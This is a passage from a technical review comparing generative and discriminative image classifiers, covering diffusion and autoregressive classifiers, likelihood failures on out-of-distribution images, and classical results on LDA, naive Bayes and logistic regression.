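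A fast discriminative classifier can do the first round of pruning. When Li and colleagues used a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to pick the 20 most likely ImageNet classes, the time fell to about 150 seconds and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 62.6%. The combined classifier is no longer purely generative, so they left it out of their other experiments.

### How much each noise level counts

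The weights can decide the prediction. Suppose a diffusion model receives a photograph of a cow and makes these errors, again invented:

| Noise | Error under "cow" | Error under "camel" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.910 | 0.906 |
| Medium | 0.300 | 0.312 |
| High | 0.050 | 0.052 |

With equal weights, the totals are 1.260 for "cow" and 1.270 for "camel", so the classifier answers "cow". If the low level counts five times as much as the others, the totals are 4.900 and 4.894, and the answer becomes "camel".

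Li and colleagues compared the true bound with equal weights on DiT. In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk repeated the comparison on DiT and on SiT, a related model. Clark and Jaini tested Stable Diffusion and Google's image generator Imagen on Caltech101, a set of photographs in about 100 classes. They measured the error in the reconstructed image x̂ instead of the error in the predicted noise ε̂, but one can be converted into the other:

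‖x − x̂‖² = ‖ε − ε̂‖² · (1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t

Weighting the noise error equally is therefore equivalent to one particular weighting of the image error, which Clark and Jaini included in their comparison. The test sets and settings differ between the rows below, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Test images | True bound | Equal weights on noise error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
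| DiT-XL, 256 × 256 pixels | ImageNet | 71.6% | 77.5% | Li and colleagues |
| DiT-XL, 512 × 512 pixels | ImageNet | 74.0% | 79.1% | Li and colleagues |
| DiT-XL | ImageNet | 66.3% | 75.1% | Sudakov and colleagues |
| SiT-XL | ImageNet | 63.2% | 68.5% | Sudakov and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion | Caltech101 | 71.9% | 71.4% | Clark and Jaini |
| Imagen | Caltech101 | 62.0% | 56.1% | Clark and Jaini |

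Equal weights give clearly higher accuracy on ImageNet but lower accuracy on Caltech101, by nearly six points for Imagen. Li and colleagues found that departing from the equal weights used in training hurt accuracy, and Sudakov and colleagues also suspect that a classifier works best with the score its model was trained on. This cannot fully explain the results, because Imagen and Stable Diffusion were also trained with equal weights on the noise error.

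Neither column had the best result on Caltech101. Clark and Jaini designed a simple weight for the image error that shrinks exponentially as the noise level rises, and it reached 68.9% with Imagen and 73.0% with Stable Diffusion. They modelled its shape on weights that a logistic regression had learned from labelled CIFAR-100 images. Weights learned this way did slightly better, at 70.2% and 73.1%, but learning them makes the classifier partly discriminative.

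A score with unequal weights can still be a kind of likelihood. Clark and Jaini cite a result by Diederik Kingma and Ruiqi Gao that some weightings correspond to the variational bound for slightly altered images, such as images with added noise. With these weightings, the classifier estimates how likely a blurrier or noisier image is under each class, and the weights affect how much fine detail counts.

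A label seems to help most at intermediate noise levels. When Li and colleagues used a single noise level on a dataset of pet breeds, accuracy was highest near the middle of the range. A plausible reason is that with little noise the network can detect the animal whatever the label is, and with heavy noise too little of the image remains to compare with the label. Imagen's second stage, which enlarges a small image, fits this account. It is given the small image while removing noise, so it does well under almost any description, and it reached only 16.1% on ImageNet as a classifier. Even so, sampling only middle noise levels worked less well than sampling evenly over the full range.

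The squared error is also open to question. Li and colleagues found that the absolute error did better on about half of their zero-shot datasets, for reasons they could not explain, and they chose between the two errors separately for each dataset. With DiT on ImageNet, the squared error was consistently better. Researchers choose the score partly by how well it classifies.

### Scoring an image token by token

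An autoregressive model avoids the bound. A separate network, the tokenizer, first converts the image into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, for example 256 tokens from a list of 16,384. The autoregressive model then gives the probability of each token given the earlier ones and the class, and the log-likelihood of the sequence is the sum

log p(x|y) = Σ_n log p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1}, y)

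Generating an image this way takes many steps, but the network can score an existing image in a single pass because all its tokens are already known. The classifier therefore needs one pass per class.

Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, turned visual autoregressive (VAR) models into classifiers. These models predict one whole grid of tokens at a time, from coarsest to finest. The plain VAR classifier reached 83.3% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 90.3% for a diffusion classifier built on DiT.

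Part of the problem was the tokenizer. When Chen and colleagues added a little noise to an image's internal representation, the reconstructed picture looked the same, but 69% of its tokens changed, and so did its likelihood. They therefore add up the likelihoods of several slightly perturbed versions:

p̃(x|y) = Σ_i p(Q(f + ε_i) | y)

Here f is the image's representation before it becomes tokens, Q converts it into tokens, and each ε_i is a small random perturbation. Using ten perturbations raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3%, but accuracy fell to 39.5% when the perturbations were ten times the best size.

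The coarse grids also make it possible to prune classes with little compute. The first five contain only 55 of the 680 tokens, but they capture the overall layout, which is often enough to rule out very different classes. A-VARC+, the full method, uses the first six grids to narrow the classes to ten, all the grids to narrow those to three, and three perturbed versions to choose among them. It also fine-tunes the model to assign low likelihoods under wrong labels.

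### Averaging over token orders

Most autoregressive image models read the tokens in a fixed order, often row by row from the top left. The order would not matter for an exact model, because the chain rule of probability gives an image the same probability in any order. A trained model's predictions do depend on the order. Sudakov and colleagues show photographs that a model classifies correctly when it reads the tokens in some orders and incorrectly in others, which is direct evidence that the model has not learned the distribution exactly.

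They used RandAR, a model trained on randomly shuffled tokens, with an extra token before each image token to give its position. For an order π, RandAR gives a likelihood p(x|π, y). Sudakov and colleagues average its logarithm over K random orders, using the same orders for every class:

log p(x|y) = log E_π[p(x|π, y)] ≥ E_π[log p(x|π, y)] ≈ (1/K) Σ_k log p(x|π_k, y)

The first expression is the likelihood averaged over all orders. The second, the average of the logarithms, is a lower bound on it, and the final sum estimates that bound. The table gives clean ImageNet accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs, for RandAR in three sizes:

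| Orders averaged (K) | Base | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| 5 | 67.7% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| 10 | 69.2% | 76.8% | 80.4% |
| 20 | 70.8% | 76.9% | 81.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the first five orders. With a single order, the large model did worse than a version trained only on row-by-row order, which reached 70.1% accuracy. Learning all orders is harder than learning one, but averaging over orders raises accuracy by more than this difficulty lowers it. Small random changes to the tokens during training later raised the large model's accuracy from 76.9% to 78.0%.

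Estimating the first expression directly gives worse results. When Sudakov and colleagues averaged the probabilities themselves over 20 orders, the extra-large model got 76.0% instead of 81.3%. They suggest that the bound works better because RandAR was trained on it. There may also be a simpler statistical reason. If two orders give log-likelihoods of −1,000 and −1,010, the first probability is about 22,000 times the second, so the second order barely affects the average of the probabilities. Averaging the logarithms gives −1,005 and weights both orders equally. The experiment therefore compares two estimates from 20 orders and doesn't show how well the exact average over all orders would classify.

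### Computing cost and accuracy on ordinary photographs

According to Sudakov and colleagues, diffusion classifiers typically need 100 to 250 network evaluations to score one class. For 1,000 classes, that means 100,000 to 250,000 evaluations per image without pruning. Using the evaluations on different noise levels works better than repeating draws at the same level. With 200 evaluations per class, DiT reached 76.8% accuracy from 200 levels but 74.9% from 50 levels with four draws each. RandAR takes 20 passes per class when its scores are averaged over 20 token orders. Sudakov and colleagues report that it was up to 25 times as fast as DiT, measured in seconds per image on the same type of graphics card, and more accurate at every setting they compared.

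In expectation, the average over orders equals the training objective of masked diffusion, in which a model sees some of the tokens and predicts the hidden ones. RandAR is faster partly because an autoregressive pass scores every token given those before it, and so covers many choices of visible tokens, while a masked diffusion pass covers one. When Sudakov and colleagues scored the same base model both ways with 20 passes, the autoregressive scoring got 70.8% and the masked diffusion scoring 66.2%. With 60 passes, the gap was one point.

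Chen and colleagues claim that A-VARC+ uses 89 times less computation than the DiT classifier. On the 100-class subset, A-VARC+ used about 4,600 billion arithmetic operations per image and reached 89.3% accuracy, while the DiT classifier used about 415,000 billion and reached 90.3%. ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network, reached 91.9% with 4.1 billion operations, less than a thousandth of what A-VARC+ used. Faster image generators have not closed this gap. Chen and colleagues also tested MeanFlow, which can generate an image in one or a few steps. With 25 draws per class, it classified only 50.3% of the images correctly, compared with 86.3% for DiT.

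The fairest comparison of accuracy is between models trained only on ImageNet-1K, the standard ImageNet training set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. Sudakov and colleagues compared such models at similar sizes and at 256 × 256 pixels:

| Classifier | Type | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with a linear probe | Discriminative | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| ViT | Discriminative | 80.3% | not reported |
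| RandAR, 20 orders | Autoregressive | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| DiT, 250 noise levels | Diffusion | 77.1% | 77.2% |
| A-VARC+ | Autoregressive | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| VAR | Autoregressive | 65.6% | 63.0% |
| LlamaGen, fixed order | Autoregressive | 64.0% | 55.9% |

ViT is an image network trained directly on the labels. DINOv2 learns from images without labels, and the linear probe is a simple classifier trained on its output. Sudakov and colleagues scored the models on 2,000 validation photographs, so results near 81% have a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The 1.4-point gap between RandAR and DINOv2 at the larger size may be due to chance, but RandAR's lead of about four points over DiT probably is not. RandAR also beat DiT on every shifted version of ImageNet they tested. A-VARC+ came within a point of DiT on 100 classes but was more than five points behind on the full set.

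These results show that a generative model can classify ordinary photographs about as well as a strong discriminative model of similar size and training data, though it needs much more computation. This doesn't establish that generative classifiers perform as well in general, because DINOv2 can learn from far more images than ImageNet-1K contains.

A better image generator is not always a better classifier. Chen and colleagues tested four sizes of VAR on the 100-class subset. Image quality improved with each increase in size, but accuracy fell from 83.3% for the smallest model to 80.8%, 75.7% and 65.0% for the larger ones. They attribute the drop to larger models predicting later tokens well from earlier ones even when given the wrong label, so the label affects the likelihood less.

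## What an image's likelihood is made of

The label had little effect on the likelihood in the larger VAR models, but it accounts for only a tiny share of the likelihood in any image model. Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a good model needs about 3 bits for each, or about 9,200 bits in all. An ideal compression program built on the model would shrink the image to a file of about that length. Knowing which of ten equally common classes the image belongs to shortens the file by at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits on average, or 0.04%. The remaining bits describe the object's position and pose, the lighting, the background and the grain.

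### House numbers and photographs of animals

Generative models once seemed a natural way to recognise unfamiliar inputs, because a system could refuse to classify any image with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a normalizing flow (an invertible network that computes an exact density). They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and another on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They then scored images from other datasets in bits, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

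| Training data | New images from the same source | Images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 bits per dimension | 2.389 (SVHN, photographs of house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 bits per dimension | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

The first model assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the kind of photograph it was trained on. The gap is about 3,300 bits per image, a thousand times the information in a ten-class label. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder showed the same pattern, and averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't correct it. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

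Nalisnick and colleagues trace the result to simple pixel statistics. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's values vary less in every colour channel. They use an approximation to show that, because of this, one family of flows will assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10 whatever the model's parameters. Moving the pixels of either dataset towards mid-grey also raised its likelihood, as this account predicts. The approximation is crude, and the derivation doesn't cover the standard Glow model, which showed the same failure.

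Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that the likelihood mostly measures how complex an image is. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, and scored the results with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. They also compressed images from a range of datasets with lossless formats such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9, so compressed file size would detect unfamiliar images about as well as the likelihood does.

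Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size L(x), with both terms in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A lossless compressor implicitly assigns every image a probability, so S compares two models of the same image. A high score means that, compared with the trained model, the general-purpose compressor does better on this image than on other images. The table shows how well each score separates CIFAR-10 from other datasets, measured as the chance that a random image from the other dataset scores as more unusual than a random CIFAR-10 image. Guessing gives 0.5.

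| Outside images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction fixes the failure on house numbers. It helps much less with CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose photographs are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10 but show different things. It made the result for TinyImageNet worse with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model that predicts an image pixel by pixel.

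Serrà and colleagues also describe an earlier likelihood ratio by Ren and colleagues, who blamed "background statistics" such as the number of black pixels around a digit. They trained a second model on randomly altered images to capture the background, and compared its likelihoods with those of the original model. Using a compressor instead avoids the extra training and two additional settings that this method needs.

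Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) offer a different explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. The most probable outcome of a random process can be very untypical of it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but nobody expects to see it. An image of a single colour may be similar. Their test therefore checks whether likelihoods are close to the values usual for the training data, so it can flag values that are too high as well as too low. It detected several of the cases that plain likelihoods had missed, although Serrà and colleagues point out that it needs a batch of inputs of the same type.

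Diffusion models have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that an image's complexity strongly affects the low-noise part of the variational bound, and proposes another complexity-corrected ratio. This effect may partly explain why the true bound, which gives low noise levels more weight, classified ImageNet photographs less accurately than an equally weighted version did.

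### Why classes can still be compared

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares different images, so anything that makes one picture harder to describe than another affects its answer. A classifier compares descriptions of the same image under different classes. By Bayes' rule, the difference for an exact model is

log p(x|y₁) − log p(x|y₂) = log [p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x)] − log [p(y₁) / p(y₂)]

The term log p(x), which contains the complexity of the image, has cancelled. Suppose a photograph takes 9,216 bits to encode under "cat" and 9,236 under "dog". If both classes are equally common, the odds are 2²⁰, about a million to one, in favour of "cat". Another cat photograph could take thousands more bits under both labels, and the odds would be the same as long as the difference was still 20 bits.

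With ten equally common classes, the right label raises an image's log-likelihood by at most 3.3 bits compared with no label, but a wrong label can lower it by any amount. The gap between the right label and a wrong one can therefore exceed 3.3 bits, as the gap of 20 bits does.

The cancellation is complete only if the model's errors are the same under every class. A trained network makes errors in the log-likelihood it assigns to fur, grass and shadows, and these errors may differ slightly between "cat" and "dog". In this example, a difference of 0.2% of the total log-likelihood would be enough to reverse the answer.

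### When maximum likelihood neglects the class

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, argue that maximum likelihood gives a model little reason to get this small part right. They split the training loss in two:

E[−log p(x, y)] = E[−log p(x)] + E[−log p(y|x)]

A model that ignores the class completely, and treats all ten as equally likely for every image, pays 3.3 bits in the second term. Spread over 3,072 values, this is about 0.001 bits per dimension, which would not even show in results with two decimals. A model that is confident and wrong can lose far more. Fetaya and colleagues trained two kinds of model on CIFAR-10, first on the likelihood alone and then with an added classification term:

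| Model | Training loss | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Likelihood only | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++ | With classification term | 85.8% | 3.34 |
| Glow | Likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Glow | With classification term | 83.2% | 3.54 |

The PixelCNN++ model with the better likelihood, by about 890 bits per image, was by far the worse classifier. A model's likelihood is therefore a poor guide to what it has learned about the classes.

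The 25.5% accuracy probably makes the general problem look worse than it is. That PixelCNN++ model used the class only to select one of ten components for predicting each pixel, which is a narrow way to supply the label. Later autoregressive models, such as RandAR and the plain VAR classifier of Chen and colleagues, do much better without a classification term. Both predict tokens instead of pixels, so they also have less irrelevant detail to model. Still, Chen and colleagues cite Fetaya and colleagues' argument as a possible reason the plain VAR classifier fell short of its rivals.

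Even in accurate models, the likelihood was also not useful for detecting mislabelled or abnormal images. The gap between an image's likelihood under the right class and under the best wrong class was much smaller than the variation between images, so a mislabelled photograph doesn't stand out. Fetaya and colleagues also blended pairs of images from different classes pixel by pixel. On MNIST, the blends had low likelihoods. On CIFAR-10, they were slightly more likely on average than real photographs, and every blend from 1,179 pairs passed a threshold that rejected about a fifth of the real test photographs. This is probably the greying effect again, since blending two photographs lowers the contrast.

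To find out why the two datasets behave differently, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. A model trained with the classification term still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its negative log-likelihood rose from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per dimension, and blends of two images again had high likelihoods. The class determines most of the pixels in plain MNIST but only a small share of them when there is a photograph behind the digit, even though the classification task is no harder.

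A nearly perfect likelihood does not guarantee good decisions, and Fetaya and colleagues prove this with a construction in many dimensions:

- Almost all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, with a small share inside the ball.
- Almost all of class 1 lies much further out, with an even smaller share inside the ball.
- The model is exact for class 1, but it spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell.

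As an invented example, suppose there are 200 dimensions, the shell is 0.1 thick, and the ball contains 1 in 1,000 examples of class 0 and 1 in 100,000 of class 1. The ball makes up only about one part in 190 million of the combined volume, so the model gives examples of class 0 almost no probability of lying there. For a point inside the ball, it therefore gives class 1 a probability above 99.9%, when the correct probability is 1%. This error adds less than 0.01 bits per example to the average loss, because so few examples lie in the ball. Yet an attacker can push almost any example of class 0 into the ball by moving it at most 0.1, and the example's likelihood rises as it moves.

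The experiments show a similar weakness. One attack searches along the path between two images while keeping the likelihood above the detection threshold. With a fixed limit on the size of the change, it succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image and on none of the MNIST digits.

### Good decisions with bad samples

Li and colleagues give a construction that separates classification from image generation completely. Take any generative classifier with equally common classes, and mix the same other distribution into every class:

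p̃(x|y) = λ · p(x|y) + (1 − λ) · p_other(x)

The second term is the same for every class, so the class with the largest p(x|y) also has the largest p̃(x|y). With λ = 0.01, 99 of every 100 generated images come from p_other, which could be random noise, and the classifier still makes the same decisions. This no longer holds if some classes are more common than others, because Bayes' rule multiplies the added term by each class's share, which favours the common classes.

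The mixture changes the probabilities but not the decisions. For the cow on sand, the likelihoods were 0.045 under "cow" and 0.095 under "camel", which gave "cow" a probability of 0.32. If p_other gives each of the four combinations of shape and background a probability of 0.25, the mixture with λ = 0.01 gives "cow" a probability of 0.4995, so the answer is still "camel", but with almost no confidence.

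Mixing damages the samples but barely affects the log-likelihood. Since p̃(x|y) is never smaller than λ · p(x|y), mixing lowers the log-likelihood by at most log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits per image, compared with a total of about 9,200 bits for a small photograph.

Loss and accuracy can still move together. Li and colleagues tracked a diffusion classifier as it trained on CelebA. At the first checkpoint they show, the generated faces had obvious flaws, but accuracy averaged over the two classes was already 90%. As the loss on validation images fell, accuracy rose. On Waterbirds, which pairs types of birds with land or water backgrounds, the loss later rose through overfitting and accuracy fell. These results are compatible with the PixelCNN++ result because checkpoints of one model share an architecture and a training loss, and differ mainly in how well they have learned the data. Two models trained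 on different losses can differ in another way, with one doing better on one part of the likelihood and worse on another.

Samples can still be informative about a classifier. Li and colleagues generated faces from the same starting noise at successive checkpoints, and the last checkpoint produced a blond man, the rarest group in CelebA. They interpret this as a sign that hair colour and gender had become less tightly linked in the model. One sequence of samples is weak evidence for that, and they themselves argue that a classifier can use a feature that its samples don't show.

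### What compression into latents and tokens removes

Many recent generative classifiers score a compressed version of the image. For the CelebA classifier, a pretrained encoder reduced each picture from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Tokenizers compress much further. A sequence of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 16,384 can carry at most 256 × 14 = 3,584 bits, whereas the same picture at 3 bits per dimension would take about 590,000 bits. A label among 1,000 classes carries up to 10 bits, which is about 0.3% of the token sequence's maximum but only 0.002% of the uncompressed picture's total. Compression therefore makes the class a larger part of what the model has to predict, as long as it preserves the evidence for the class.

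The choice of encoder can greatly affect accuracy. Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained encoder with principal component analysis, keeping the four directions of greatest variation in each patch of 8 × 8 pixels. They fitted it separately to each dataset to rule out any benefit from pretraining. Accuracy on slides from an unseen hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, and the results on CelebA also improved, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. Their conclusion that the pretrained encoder has no consistent effect in either direction is fair, although the drop of nearly 18 points on Waterbirds is large.

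Tokens also make it possible to see which parts of an image carry information about the class. For each token, Chen and colleagues compute the logarithm of the ratio between its probability given the class and the earlier tokens and its probability given the earlier tokens alone. Tokens that are equally predictable with and without the label score zero. In a photograph of a little blue heron, the high scores fell on regions associated with the label, and subtracting the scores for "goose" showed which regions favoured one bird over the other.

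All of these classifiers use a score at least related to the likelihood. Jaini and colleagues tried a different score with Muse, an image generator that fills in hidden tokens. They had Muse redraw a test image once for each class and chose the class whose picture was closest to the original. Even on clean photographs, accuracy was close to chance. When Muse could not produce a realistic picture of the requested class, it returned the original almost unchanged, so the least suitable labels were often chosen. For a bottle with the texture of a bear, the closest pictures came from the prompts for an airplane, a car and a truck.

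Jaini and colleagues say that another way of extracting decisions from Muse might work better. Parti, which also works on tokens, did classify images when they scored it by likelihood. RandAR classified most ImageNet photographs correctly with masked diffusion scoring. Muse's failure is therefore more likely to come from the distance score than from the way it generates images.

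## Limited data and wrong assumptions

Trained classifiers can disagree where exact ones would not, partly because of limited data and misspecification. Statisticians have studied both problems since the 1970s, using models simple enough to analyse by hand. They took their test data from the same source as their training data, so their results don't bear directly on shortcuts. Two recent experiments add a spurious feature to such models and reach opposite conclusions. Below, d is the number of features and n the number of training examples.

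### When the generative model is right

In 1975 the statistician Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the modern form of Fisher's method. LDA models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean, μ₊ or μ₋. Both classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. Like logistic regression, LDA gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Its weights are

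w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The two methods can therefore produce the same classifiers, but they find the weights differently. LDA calculates them from estimated means and covariances, while logistic regression fits them to the labels.

Efron assumed that the data really were Gaussian with a shared covariance, so that both methods converge on the best possible classifier. He asked how fast they get there. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, restate his measure, the asymptotic relative efficiency of logistic regression:

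lim (n → ∞) [expected excess error of LDA] / [expected excess error of logistic regression]

Efron found that the excess error of LDA, meaning its error rate above that of the best possible classifier, was typically between one half and two thirds that of logistic regression. Both excess errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so logistic regression needs about 1.5 to 2 times as many examples to do as well as LDA.

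The difference can be small in absolute terms. If the two classes are equally common, Lee and Wang's formulas give LDA an excess error of approximately

d · φ(Δ/2) · (1 + Δ²/4) / (Δ · n)

where Δ is the distance between the class means, measured in within-class standard deviations, and φ is the standard normal density. With 10 features, 1,000 examples and Δ = 3, the best possible error is 6.7% and LDA's expected error is 0.14 percentage points higher. At Efron's ratios, logistic regression would be 0.21 to 0.28 points above the best.

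Lee and Wang extend the comparison to support vector machines, which look for the widest-margin boundary between the classes without estimating probabilities. When the best possible error was between 4% and 10%, support vector machines were two fifths to two thirds as efficient as LDA. A correct model of the inputs therefore helps a classifier use its data well. Methods that model more are not always more efficient, though, because a smoothed version of the support vector machine was more efficient than logistic regression.

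### How many examples each method needs

Ng and Jordan compare logistic regression with naive Bayes without assuming that the generative model is right. For continuous features, naive Bayes is LDA with every covariance between different features set to zero.

Ng and Jordan show that with unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. Both are linear classifiers, and in this analysis logistic regression converges to the best linear classifier. Logistic regression gets close to its limiting error rate with a number of examples proportional to d, the number of features, and in the worst case it needs that many. Naive Bayes can get close to its own limiting error rate, which may be higher, with a number proportional to log d.

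The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates each feature separately. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, and naive Bayes estimates how often it is present in each class. With k examples per class, the chance that one estimate is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2 · exp(−0.02k). For at least a 95% chance that all 2d estimates are within 0.1 of the true values, 565 examples per class are enough for a thousand features, and 910 for a million.

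Naive Bayes can make wrong decisions even when its estimates are accurate, because it adds up one term per feature, and small errors in the terms can add up to an error that grows with d. Its decisions are reliable only if the total evidence for the right class usually grows with d as well. Ng and Jordan show that the average evidence grows with d if the label gives information about a fixed fraction of the features. The evidence must also not vary too much between examples, which is true if the features are independent within each class. A dataset with one core feature, one spurious feature and a thousand irrelevant ones does not meet the fixed-fraction condition, so their theorem does not apply.

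Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes with logistic regression on 15 datasets from a public repository. As they expected, naive Bayes did better on most datasets when there were few examples, and logistic regression caught up and often overtook it as the number of examples grew. In the exceptions, which were mainly small datasets, logistic regression never caught up.

Efron found no such gap in speed because he used LDA with a full covariance matrix. With fewer than about d examples, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so LDA cannot learn much faster than logistic regression. The excess error above also grows in proportion to d. The logarithmic result therefore depends on the independence assumption, and a generative model without it may not have the same advantage.

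### Objections and an extension

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, question whether naive Bayes and logistic regression are a fair pair to compare. Only naive Bayes assumes that features are independent given the class, so the two differ in that assumption as well as in how they are trained. LDA with a full covariance matrix is a closer match for logistic regression.

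They repeated the experiments on the same 15 datasets. On the eight with continuous features, the generative method did better with small training sets and logistic regression overtook it with larger ones in all eight when LDA assumed independent features, and in six when LDA used the full covariance matrix. The same pattern appeared in three of the seven datasets with discrete features. LDA with the full matrix did worse than the independent version on small training sets and better on large ones.

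Xue and Titterington also simulated 16 datasets with two features each. When the data met LDA's assumptions, the matching version of LDA did best at every training size they tried. On log-normal data, which are lopsided and have a long tail, logistic regression did better, especially with many examples, and there was no convincing sign that LDA approached its limiting error faster. They conclude that the choice should depend on whether one has more confidence in the model of p(y|x) or in the model of p(x, y). They add that a wrong assumption may explain fast learning, because a model that is too simple has less to estimate.

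Two-feature simulations can't show how the required number of examples grows with the number of features, d, and the result on continuous data supports Ng and Jordan for the pair they studied, naive Bayes and logistic regression. The objection to generalising from naive Bayes to all generative classifiers is stronger, because diffusion and autoregressive models do not assume that pixels or words are independent given the class.

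Ng and Jordan's analysis covered only two classes and let logistic regression minimise the number of training errors directly, which is impractical. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) analyses the logistic loss used in practice and allows any fixed number of classes. With d features, the required number of examples is still at most of order log d for naive Bayes and d for logistic regression, under similar conditions, including that a fixed fraction of the features must distinguish any two classes.

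They then trained both methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using features from pretrained image networks. Naive Bayes approached its limit faster in every setting. When the networks had been pretrained on labels, it led at first and then fell behind. These results give the theory some relevance to modern networks, but both methods used the same feature extractor and differed only in the last layer.

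### A thousand noise features and one shortcut

Li and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to study what happens when there is a shortcut. The label y is −1 or +1, and each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature is Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ.
- The spurious feature is either B or −B. Its sign matches the label 90% of the time.
- The noise features are Gaussian with mean 0 and tell nothing about the label.

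The main experiment used σ = 0.15 and 1,024 noise features with a variance of 0.36. At this σ, the core feature is almost always nearer to its own class's mean than to the wrong one, so a classifier could use it alone and make almost no errors. Li and colleagues compared LDA with logistic regression that had no penalty on large weights, and measured accuracy on the minority group, where the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

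LDA and logistic regression had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but LDA did much better on the minority group, where it was essentially as accurate as on the majority. LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression kept significant weight on that feature until it had thousands of examples. Logistic regression also put more weight on the noise.

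When some linear rule fits the training labels perfectly, gradient descent on logistic regression moves towards the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. The noise part of each example has a length of about 0.6 × √1024 = 19.2, so a weight vector of length 1/19.2, or about 0.05, pointing along that noise gives the example a score of 1. It barely affects the other examples, because random directions in 1,024 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Memorising 32 examples this way takes a weight vector of length about 0.3, compared with at least 1 for fitting them with the core feature alone. The maximum-margin solution therefore relies heavily on the noise. If B is large, a small weight on the spurious feature also fits nine tenths of the examples, and weights along the noise can fit the rest.

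Memorising gets harder as examples accumulate. By the same estimate, it becomes as hard as using the core feature at around 370 examples, so logistic regression should improve only once it has hundreds of examples. It actually improved more slowly.

With 16 examples and 1,026 features, LDA's estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, a difficulty Ng and Jordan identified in Efron's setting. Any implementation must use a substitute for the inverse, such as a pseudo-inverse that ignores directions in which the data do not vary. LDA's results with so few examples therefore depend on this substitute as well as on the generative approach.

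### The reversal, worked out for unlimited data

Li and colleagues then raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6 and repeated the experiment. LDA now did consistently worse than logistic regression, both on ordinary test data and on the minority group. They explain this with their hypothesis about consistent features, under which a core feature loses its advantage as it gets noisier.

A calculation for unlimited data and no noise features shows that this is only part of the explanation. The calculation is not in their paper, but it uses their data and the formula for LDA's weights. Under y = +1, the spurious feature has a mean of 0.9B − 0.1B = 0.8B and a variance of B² − 0.64B² = 0.36B². The class means differ by 1.6B, so LDA gives the feature a weight of 1.6B / 0.36B² = 4.44/B. A feature value of B therefore adds 4.44 to the log-odds of y = +1, whatever B is.

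The correct figure is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so LDA counts the spurious evidence about twice as heavily as it should. This happens because LDA treats a two-valued feature as normally distributed. It overstates the evidence for any correlation short of perfect, and the error grows as the correlation gets stronger. If the spurious feature were right 75% of the time, LDA would count it as 1.33 instead of the correct 1.10.

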